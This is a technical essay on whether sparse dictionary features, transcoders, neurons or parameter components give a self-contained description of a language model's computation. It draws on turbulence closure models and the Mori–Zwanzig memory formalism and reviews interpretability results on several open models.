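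Features' lack of a scale matters because a closure model is easiest to justify when the details it omits are much smaller than the ones it keeps. Molecules are so much smaller than a piston that a gas law works without tracking them individually. Turbulence is harder because eddies come in all sizes, and those just below the grid spacing interact strongly with those just above it. But the strongest interactions are still near the grid spacing, whereas a feature missing from a dictionary could affect any of the others.

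Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that a trained network has a finest level of structure, below which it treats differences as noise. They want interpretability tools to match that level and to come with bounds on how much the discarded detail can affect the result. If researchers could establish such bounds, they might not need a closure model, because they could show that the missing term is small.

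### Has anyone built a closure model for features?

No published work appears to have calculated an explicit correction from latents alone and then run the network on its own output with that correction added, though several methods come close.

The local replacement model has a term where the missing one would go, but that term comes from the original model's run on the same prompt, as Barez and colleagues describe. In fluid dynamics, this would be like recording the exact subgrid stress during a full simulation and feeding it into a coarse one. The coarse simulation would reproduce that flow, but it couldn't predict a new one.

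The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on altered streams make up for missing information without running the original neurons. But their correction is mixed in with their approximation of the MLPs, so nobody can isolate it as a separate term or check how much of the error it predicts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski built a more explicit correction, but for neurons. They trained a matrix to correct the combined output of each MLP's most active neurons. Without it, the error was larger than the variance of the output. The matrix acts only on those neurons' combined output, as a closure model should, but finding the most active neurons requires computing every neuron's activation first.

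A similar matrix for latents would be easy to train. Engels and colleagues took a step in this direction when they predicted part of one dictionary's error from its reconstruction alone. That is an a priori result, and experience with turbulence suggests that it is weak evidence of how well the network would run with the prediction added at every layer.

Nested dictionaries might also allow a version of Germano's method. Researchers could treat the latents found only in the larger dictionary as a known remainder for the smaller one, fit a correction for it, and apply the same kind of correction to what the larger dictionary still misses. This would work only if the two remainders behaved alike. Measurements by Engels and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do, because in the middle layers larger dictionaries mostly removed the linear part of the error and left the nonlinear part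 about the same size.

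## Does what the features omit return as memory of earlier layers?

A correction calculated from the current features can't restore information that those features lack, but the features of earlier layers might. Earlier layers computed whatever the current layer's dictionary leaves out, so if their features helped produce it, they also help predict it. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism from statistical physics makes this exact. If we drop some of a system's variables, their influence returns as a dependence on the past values of the variables we keep.

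### Eliminating one variable

Let $x$ be a feature that the description keeps and $y$ one that it omits, and suppose that each layer computes

$$x_{n+1} = a x_n + b y_n, \qquad y_{n+1} = c x_n + d y_n .$$

Here $c$ is the influence of the kept feature on the omitted one, $b$ is the influence in the other direction, and $d$ is the share of the omitted feature that survives to the next layer. Applying the second equation repeatedly gives $y_n$ in terms of its starting value and the earlier values of $x$. Substituting the result into the first equation gives

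$$x_{n+1} = a x_n + bc \sum_{k=1}^{n} d^{\,k-1} x_{n-k} + b\, d^{\,n} y_0 .$$

$y$ has disappeared except for its starting value, $y_0$. The next value of $x$ now depends on its current value, all its earlier values and $y_0$. The weights on the earlier values form the memory kernel, which contains the factor $bc$ because an influence has to pass from $x$ into $y$ and back.

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, the memory weights are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Starting from $x_0 = 1$ and $y_0 = 0$, the next three values of $x$ are 0.9, 0.91 and 0.959, while a law without memory would give 0.729 for the third. If $d = 1$ instead, every past value keeps a weight of 0.1, no matter how old it is, and the effect of $y_0$ never fades either.

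Past values can also help by revealing what $y$ must have been. The first equation implies that $y_{n-1} = (x_n - a x_{n-1})/b$, and using this to eliminate $y$ gives a much shorter law:

$$x_{n+1} = (a+d)\,x_n + (bc - ad)\,x_{n-1} = 1.4\,x_n - 0.35\,x_{n-1} .$$

This law is exact from the second step on, whatever $y_0$ was, but its coefficients are misleading about causes. If someone raises $x_n$ by 1 and leaves $y_n$ alone, $x_{n+1}$ rises by 0.9. The longer formula predicts this correctly, while the short law predicts a rise of 1.4. Two laws with memory can therefore make the same predictions for a system left undisturbed but different predictions for interventions.

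### The general equation

The formalism grew out of attempts to describe a heavy particle in a fluid without tracking the molecules that hit it. *Introducing Memory in Coarse-Grained Molecular Simulations* recounts that Paul Langevin did this in 1908 by replacing the molecules with friction and random impacts. Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig later derived equations of this form from the full equations of motion.

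Let $R_n$ be the operator that advances a quantity $g_n$ by one step. A projection $P$ keeps the part of $g_n$ that the description can express, and $Q = I - P$ keeps the rest. Then

$$g_{n+1} = R_n P g_n + R_n \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \Phi(n,m)\, P g_m + R_n\, \Phi(n,0)\, Q g_0, \qquad \Phi(n,m) = Q R_{n-1} \cdots Q R_m .$$

The three terms correspond to those in the example, where $P$ keeps $x$ and each further factor $QR$ multiplies the omitted part by $d$. Physicists call the last term noise because it depends on starting values they usually don't know. The same equation applies to nonlinear systems if $g$ is a function of the state or a probability distribution over states, since these evolve linearly even when the state doesn't.

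Chorin, Hald and Kupferman (2000), in *Optimal prediction and the Mori–Zwanzig representation of irreversible processes*, connected the formalism to the problem of computing a few variables of a system too complex to simulate in full. *Optimal prediction with memory* describes their approach as drawing the omitted variables' starting values from a probability distribution and systematically using conditional expectations. If $P$ is a conditional expectation, the first term contains the average effect of the omitted variables given the current values of the retained ones, which is what the best closure model $C(f)$ supplies. But a good approximation also needs memory when a simulation leaves a lot unresolved, according to *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction* (2001).

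The equation is exact because it only rearranges the original one, so it doesn't simplify anything until someone drops a term. Calculating $\Phi$ means following the omitted variables, which is usually about as hard as simulating the whole system. The hope is that memory fades, so that a few past values are enough. In *Learning Reduced Systems via Deep Neural Networks with Memory*, Fu, Chang and Xiu (2020) assume that it does, meaning that beyond some fixed memory length, the past changes the memory term by no more than a chosen error. They train neural networks to predict a system's next observed values from the current ones and a few earlier ones. They don't prove the assumption, but they argue that it usually holds when the observed variables represent the system well.

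The number of past values needed depends heavily on $d$. In the example, if $d = 0.5$, the weights beyond the fifth past value add up to about 0.006. If $d = 0.95$, it takes 113 past values to reach the same level, which is more than the number of layers in most language models.

### Treating layers as time steps

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, derived this equation for neural networks by treating each layer as a time step. Their networks compute $X_{n+1} = F_n(X_n) + \xi_n$, where the $\xi_n$ are independent random vectors and the weights can differ from layer to layer. One version of the equation carries the probability distribution of the activations forwards from the input, while the other works backwards from the output to give the expected output for each possible state of a layer.

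Nearly all their analysis concerns the backward version, in which "memory" extends over layers closer to the output, though they expect similar results for the forward version. Their projection also keeps certain functions of a layer's activations, such as all the linear ones, rather than features selected from a dictionary. For both reasons, the memory term in their theorems is not quite the dependence of current features on features in earlier layers.

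They proved that memory fades if each application of $QR$ shrinks whatever it acts on. If it reduces the squared size to at most a fraction $\kappa < 1$, then $n$ layers reduce it to at most $\kappa^n$. Enough random noise guarantees this whatever the weights are, provided that each layer's output stays between −1 and 1 before the noise. For noise spread evenly between $-b_n$ and $b_n$, the required amplitude in very wide layers approaches

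$$b_n = n + \tfrac12 .$$

At $n = 10$, the noise would range over ±10.5 while the signal stays within ±1.

Even this much noise may not erase the network's memory of earlier layers, because of how the theorem measures size. Venturi and Li integrate a function's square over every state the layer could be in, and increasing noise enlarges that region from layer to layer. With 100 neurons and amplitudes of 0.5 and 1.5, the region grows about $10^{22}$-fold in one step. A prediction that passes back unchanged from the later layer to the earlier one therefore shrinks enormously on this measure, although no information is lost. Averaging the square over the region removes this effect, but the same bound then guarantees fading only if the amplitude exceeds about 144 for 100 neurons. The bound also holds for a description that keeps only a constant, so noise this strong would erase the kept features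 along with the omitted ones.

Venturi and Li's only numerical test of memory used a noiseless network with two layers of 20 neurons, fitted to a wavy function of one variable. They kept the second layer's weights small so that its tanh neurons stayed close to linear. The part that a linear description omitted was then only 0.00075 times the size of the output function, so they could replace the second layer with a linear function, which reduces the number of parameters from 480 to 61. But they warn that ordinary training, without such a constraint, doesn't guarantee a small memory term. They also note that a network without memory in their sense is essentially a one-layer network, so a short memory of this kind would mean that depth adds little.

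The paper proves that the equation is exact and gives sufficient conditions for memory to fade. It doesn't test those conditions on networks trained without constraints, or on transformers.

### Does the remainder fade in a transformer?

A transformer doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It normally runs without added noise, and the entries of its residual stream can go far outside ±1. Anything in the stream also stays there unless a layer cancels it, so in the example's terms, $d = 1$ by default.

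The effective value of $d$ can fall as the stream grows. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the layer's computation therefore depends much more on the stream's direction than on its length. If the stream's length grew by 5 percent per layer, an old component that stayed the same size would have half its original influence after about 14 layers. Later layers can also cancel a component. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lists several studies of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers remove earlier ones.

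Some experiments suggest that disturbances fade. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) perturbed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and found that it returned close to its original path, most reliably in the lower layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the stream. Over later layers, the disturbance's component along that vector shrank exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams rose back towards 1. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that models partly correct faults injected in early and middle layers, but that the last layers leave too little room for correction.

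These measurements don't show that the information is gone. The recovery in Llama was visible in a low-dimensional summary of the stream, which could miss a disturbance in other directions. A later layer could also rotate a disturbance, shrinking its component along the original vector even if its total size didn't fall. Cosine similarity also rises as the stream grows, even if the disturbance stays the same size. A disturbance of length 1 at right angles to the stream gives a cosine of 0.981 when the stream has length 5 and 0.9998 when it has length 50.

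*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that disturbances grew instead. It moved the stream by a distance of 5.0, either by turning it or by changing its length. By the final layer, the distance had grown to 123.8 when the stream was turned and 38.9 when its length was changed. Absolute distances overstate the effect if the stream itself grows a lot, but the 25-fold increase after turning is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers generally erase disturbances.

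Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the size and direction of the disturbances. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the residual stream at an early layer of six language models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the change in the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. The theory of computing in superposition predicts that a model damps interference while preserving features, so it should resist a disturbance along a mixture of two feature directions more than one along either direction alone.

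To test this, they used directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and summarised the model's response with an exponent $p$. A value of 2 means only the overall size of the disturbance matters, and a higher value means the model is especially sensitive to the individual directions. They found about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The concept result held in all six models, but the effect is small. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, $p = 2.3$ means an even mixture of them has to be only about 5 percent larger than a disturbance along one of them to have the same effect.

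Error correction of this kind would make noise fade sooner, but not features that a dictionary has missed, because the model preserves its features whether or not the dictionary has latents for them. Reconstruction errors probably contain missed features, so part of the error should persist for many layers.

A more direct test would measure the memory kernel. Researchers could predict an MLP's output from the current latents, then add the latents from one layer back, then two, and see how far back they can go before adding another layer stops reducing the error. No published study appears to have done this for a language model.

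### Cross-layer transcoders as a description with memory

The cross-layer transcoder has something like a memory term, since its prediction of each MLP's output uses latents from earlier layers. The decoders that write from those layers correspond to the memory kernel. In the local replacement model, the error terms correspond to the noise term, because they supply what neither current nor earlier latents predict. But a Mori–Zwanzig kernel is derived from the equations for the omitted variables, whereas these decoders are trained to fit data, and different decoders may fit equally well.

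Letting latents write to later layers avoids repeated latents, but the evidence that it improves prediction is mixed. In the language model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little difference between the two in an image-recognition transformer. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, and got worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. In that model, earlier latents evidently didn't supply much of what the current ones lacked.

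Unlimited memory can also make closure trivial, because first-layer latents that identify every token determine all later states. A cross-layer transcoder is more restricted, since it adds latents linearly and only at the same position. With enough latents, it can still store answers that the network computes in several steps.

### Steps that disappear

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network whose mechanism the researchers knew because they had set its weights by hand. The network has four inputs, $u_1$ to $u_4$, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether $u_1$ differs from $u_2$ and $u_3$ also differs from $u_4$. Two first-layer neurons compare the first pair,

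$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2 - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - u_1 - 1),$$

and two more compare the second pair. Exactly one neuron in each group outputs 1 if the pair differs. A single second-layer neuron adds up the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The others detected cases where a pair didn't differ. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced the network perfectly, but its second-layer latents took the first layer's results as input, as the real neuron does.

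The two accounts give different results under intervention. When both pairs differ, the second-layer neuron receives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If someone erases one of the two first-layer results from the stream, the neuron receives 0 and the answer changes to no. In the cross-layer account, the first-layer latents have already written the answer, so it stays yes unless the altered stream activates a second-layer latent. The short law with coefficients 1.4 and −0.35 fails in the same way.

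The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It penalizes each active latent according to the length of its output directions concatenated into one vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers therefore has a length of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.4, while two separate latents of length 1 have a total of 2. The shortcut needs more latents in the dictionary, but the penalty counts only the active ones. With ten pairs instead of two, the network would need 20 first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron, while a lookup table would need 1,024 latents for the yes cases alone. Only one of those latents would be active at a time, so larger dictionaries make shortcuts more feasible.

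Evidence from language models points the same way but is less conclusive. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders with matched training had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, but from all layers of a set of per-layer transcoders. Different groups trained the two kinds of Gemma transcoder, so differences in training may explain some of this result.

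In one example, Gemma completes the MIT software licence with "sell", which follows a list of other verbs. The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also activated on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph made the completion look like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph suggested that Gemma used general grammar, supplemented by some memorised knowledge of the licence.

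A defender of cross-layer transcoders could reply that this one may have missed a feature, as any dictionary can. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and per-layer transcoders can make the opposite error and present one persistent feature as a chain of steps. The toy example is also tiny, and a lookup table might need far too many latents for a realistic number of inputs.

One could also reply that the lookup table is a good description if the aim is prediction. Informational closure allows a forecast to use the whole past of the higher-level variables, and the transcoder's forecasts are exact on the 16 inputs. On this view, the missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. That is a fair standard for a predictive law, and one could test the toy network against it with input values between −1 and 1. But accurate forecasts are not enough for anyone who wants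 to know which steps the network takes or what will happen if one of them changes.

The researchers suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer that a latent writes to, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to several layers. An informal trial of a similar change on Qwen 3 models made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers. The researchers also suggest letting latents write only to the next few layers, which would cut off the memory kernel after a fixed length. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Shortcuts would still be possible within the window, and the researchers haven't yet tested how many shortcuts this limit would prevent.

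## Do neurons or parameter components give a more self-contained description?

A network can be described using a subset of its neurons, or parts of its weights, instead of latents. A record of the residual stream and every neuron's activation is trivially closed, but it is no easier to understand than the network itself. The fair comparison is between a dictionary with a few active latents and a description that keeps only a few neurons per token.

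### Keeping the most active neurons

Most recent open language models use gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$. Its activation is

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function close to the ReLU. If $g_i \cdot x$ is large and positive, $\sigma$ barely changes it, so the activation is approximately

$$(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = \tfrac14\Big[\big((u_i + g_i)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((u_i - g_i)\cdot x\big)^2\Big].$$

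A large positive activation therefore requires a large component of $x$ along $u_i + g_i$, and a large negative one requires a large component along $u_i - g_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Like a latent, each unit then has one input direction and one output direction.

They kept between 32 and 128 of these units per layer and token, set the rest to zero, and corrected the output with a trained linear map. These sparsified MLPs preserved predictions better than transcoders across the models they tested, not only in Gemma 3 4B.

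The sparsified MLP is also a much shorter law than a transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, the three matrices of one MLP contain about 79 million weights, and the correction adds 6.6 million. A transcoder with 262,144 latents for the same layer has 1.3 billion weights. But the sparsified MLP is short because it is the network's own law with some terms dropped. It still has to evaluate every neuron to find the most active ones, so it doesn't meet the stricter reading of closure, which rules out using the neurons' weights.

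### Latents that copy neurons

Many transcoder latents turn out to be neurons under another name. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the input and output directions of the same neuron. Such latents are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. These are the figures for one family of transcoders, two thirds of the way through each model:

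| Model | Neuron-aligned share of latents | Neuron-aligned share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The dictionaries are all the same size, so larger models have more neurons per latent, which explains the rise in the first column. In most of the 13 public transcoders studied, neuron-aligned latents account for more than half of the activations at this depth. The lowest share was 38 percent, for a cross-layer transcoder.

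Neuron-aligned latents also account for nearly all of the agreement between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-aligned latents alone gave the same similarity, while the rest gave only about 0.05. The Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, so this suggests that the other latents would poorly predict the effects of small interventions.

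However, 0.3 is low even for the whole transcoder. After the best possible rescaling, its Jacobian still misses 91 percent of the MLP's Jacobian, measured by squared size. In late layers, the most active neurons matched or beat the transcoder on this test without any correction, but they had an advantage because their contributions are terms in the MLP's own Jacobian.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random seeds to see which latents recur. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 latents in one run had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were aligned with a neuron. With a million latents, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those were neuron-aligned. At both sizes, nearly all neuron-aligned latents recurred. The number of recurring latents that didn't match a neuron grew from 2,200 to 11,500, so wide transcoders seem to capture some stable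 structure that isn't visible in single neurons.

Some of the instability comes from training. In one of the two training set-ups, the other latents often stayed close to their random starting directions, so we would expect them to differ between runs. When the researchers started the encoder at neuron directions instead, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss sooner. The training objective evidently allows dictionaries that follow the neurons much more closely, so the shares in the table depend on how these transcoders were trained.

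Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents aligned with these neurons in public transcoders. Removing those latents' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, while removing other latents that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect. For addition, at least, the transcoder latents mostly relabel neurons that the model already has.

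### What the neurons miss

Transcoders do better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they picked the neuron and the transcoder latent that best distinguished texts containing both words in order from texts containing only one of them. The chosen neurons distinguished these texts well, but the text that activated a neuron most hardly ever contained the pair. The text that activated the chosen latent most contained the pair in 75.6 percent of cases.

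That figure doesn't hold for transcoders in general. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder reached 2.6 percent and a nested one 21.7 percent. Neurons can also do better than near zero. They reached 20.1 percent in a Gemma 4 model that has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token. The test also didn't examine whether later layers respond to "social security" differently from how they respond to the two words separately, and a latent for the pair belongs in a feature-level law only if they do. On 113 broader classification tasks, the best single neuron matched or slightly outperformed the best single latent in all eight models.

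Neurons are also a weaker choice in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, neuron-aligned latents account for almost none of the activations in the first layers and for more than half only from around the middle of the model. This may be because early neurons respond to more unrelated things than later ones do, which would make them less useful as latents.

Even in late layers, a neuron's meaning depends on how active it is. In one test, a language model was given ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as latents when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A neuron-aligned latent is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it seems to keep the clearer part of the neuron's activity.

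A few neurons together can represent something that none of them represents alone. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, each of which also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has latents for "red" that combine two to four neurons. Keeping those three neurons would preserve the information, but a law written in neurons would need three terms, while a law written in latents would need only one. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve some real polysemanticity.

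### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which are the same for every text, and asks which parts of them the network needs on a given text. In the adversarial version by Bushnaq and colleagues, each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_c p_c\, q_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each piece reads the input along one direction, $q_c$, and writes to the output along another, $p_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ is the remainder, which training keeps small. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so their directions can overlap, as features do in superposition.

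A second network estimates the importance $\gamma_c$ of every piece at every token, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (needed). The method then runs the model with altered weights,

$$W(m) = \sum_c m_c\, p_c\, q_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad \gamma_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1 .$$

A needed parameter component stays fully on, while an unneeded one can take any value between off and on. The model's predictions should stay the same whichever values the unneeded components take. It is impossible to check every combination, so training uses random ones and an adversary that searches for the most damaging. Other penalties keep the number of needed components low and encourage a component with two unrelated functions to split into two.

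### Why surviving any removal is a strong demand

A description can predict the output perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose two pieces add 1 and −1 to the same quantity. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes all the unneeded pieces together could label both as unneeded. Removing just one changes the quantity by 1, so this test counts both as needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For every text in the training set, one could invent a component whose weights produce the right output for that text, and label it as needed only there. One more component would make the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the needed component on each text gives perfect predictions, but the result is a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. It fails the stricter test because switching on components invented for other texts would disturb the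 output.

The same reasoning counts against splitting. Ten nearly identical pieces could each do the same job, with a different one labelled as needed on each kind of text. One piece alone would then give the right output, but switching on all ten would make the output about ten times too large.

A decomposition that passes the test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together must work on both. A general law requires this, but the local replacement models built separately for each prompt don't provide it.

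Requiring complete robustness would be too strict for a network with superposition, because an adversary could exploit interference. Suppose 100 unneeded circuits each randomly contribute 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. Their total is typically about 0.1. If an adversary removes the negative half and keeps the positive half, the total rises to about 0.5, although no single circuit matters. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for all the texts in a batch, so it can't tune them to the interference on one text. They accept that the unneeded circuits are slightly involved in the computation. As with feature-level laws, leaving those circuits out is an approximation that nearly always works.

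### The test on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices of their 67-million-parameter model, including those in attention. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token. These are the losses when they ran the model on the pieces without the leftover $\Delta$:

| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
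| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Needed pieces, with the others partly on at random | 2.84 |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 |

Switching on the supposedly unneeded components lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, so together they still contribute something. The decomposition also failed when the search for harmful removals ran longer, with the KL divergence from the original predictions rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. The method therefore only partly passes the test it aims to pass.

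The decomposition increased loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way did for the same number of active units, however the researchers counted those units. But those transcoders were trained to reconstruct MLP outputs, while the decomposition was trained to preserve predictions. When both were trained to preserve predictions, the decomposition no longer performed better in general, but its performance was still steadier across the three replacement protocols.

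The evidence on splitting is encouraging for parameter components. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and neither sparsity nor accuracy changed much. Transcoders used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested. In a per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of the latents in the small version had more than one close match in the large version, compared with 2.7 percent of parameter components.

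The second comparison is weaker, because pieces from different runs often don't match at all. Across random seeds, the write directions of the most similar pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained to reconstruct activations. The splitting test requires a similarity of 0.5 for a match, so it would show few multiple matches whether or not the pieces split. The steady number of pieces in use is better evidence, though it comes mainly from small models.

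Parameter decomposition also has the advantage of covering attention, which transcoders do not replace. One pair of pieces, from the query and key matrices that determine where a token attends, accounts for much of the model's attention to recent tokens and acts through several attention heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

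Even so, the pieces don't yet form a closed description. The network that selects the needed pieces takes as input the original model's activations at every layer and position, including later positions in the text. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the original model. No part of the method predicts the needed pieces at one layer from those at the previous layer. The MLP pieces also write into the original neurons, whose nonlinearities still apply, so a law for the pieces would have to include the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly pieces influence one another but can't be used to compute the output without the original model.

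### Dictionaries trained on the output

One could also keep latents but choose them for their effects. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activations at one layer with a dictionary's output, ran the rest of the network as usual and trained the dictionary to preserve the final predictions. A second version also had to preserve the activations at later layers. Its loss is

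$$\mathrm{KL} \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i \;+\; \frac{\beta}{L-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer with the dictionary, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the dictionary. The first version leaves out the last term. Neither version has to reconstruct the activations at layer $\ell$ itself.

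These are the results for three dictionaries at layer 6 of GPT-2 that do similar damage to the predictions:

| Trained to preserve | Average active latents | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new versions need at most about half as many active latents, which suggests that many of an ordinary dictionary's latents represent things that hardly affect the predictions.

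A dictionary trained only to preserve a model's predictions may do so through different computations from the model's own. Suppose a later layer produces the same output when either of two directions is active, and ordinary text activates only the first. The dictionary could write to the second without changing the predictions. Braun and colleagues found that their first version changed the later layers' activations much more than an ordinary dictionary did. Some of those changes could lie in directions that no layer reads, so they don't prove that the computations differ. But such dictionaries vary across random seeds, which shows that many different sets of latents can produce nearly the same predictions.

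Adding the later activations to the loss removed most of both problems. In later layers, the second version matched the original activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary, and its latents were similar across seeds. Its extra loss term is also closer to a closure test than KL divergence is, because it compares intermediate activations as well as the final output. However, the later layers still run on their original neurons, so the experiment tests whether latents at one layer hold enough information for the rest of the network. It doesn't give a rule relating them to latents at the next layer.

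### Does closure select a level?

Closure alone can't show whether neurons or features are the right level, because a system can have several closed levels at once. If the full neuron state and a complete set of features are both closed, the choice depends on which gives a shorter law or variables that people can understand.

A description that is only approximately closed can have a small gap simply because it records very little, such as only whether the text is in French, so the size of the gap is not enough to choose between descriptions. A fair comparison needs the same target for every description, and the choice of target can change which one does best. Transcoders do better than sparsified neurons if the target is the MLP's output, but worse if it is the model's final predictions.

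A more useful comparison would test what each description adds to the other. Let $y$ be the next MLP's output, $a$ the activations of the 50 strongest neurons at each token and $z$ the activations of about 50 latents. A researcher could train predictors of $y$ from $a$, from $z$ and from both, including activations at earlier tokens. If adding $z$ to $a$ reduced the error much more than adding $a$ to $z$, the latents would hold information that the strongest neurons lack. If neither addition helped, the two descriptions would be equally informative about $y$, and the one with the shorter law would be preferable. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

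For now, sparse neurons are a reasonable default in late layers, because the rule they follow is known exactly and many of the latents that recur there are copies of them. The case for latents is stronger in early layers and for narrow concepts such as word pairs. A description could use latents in early layers and neurons in later ones, but researchers would have to test the combination, because two descriptions that are each closed may not be closed when combined.
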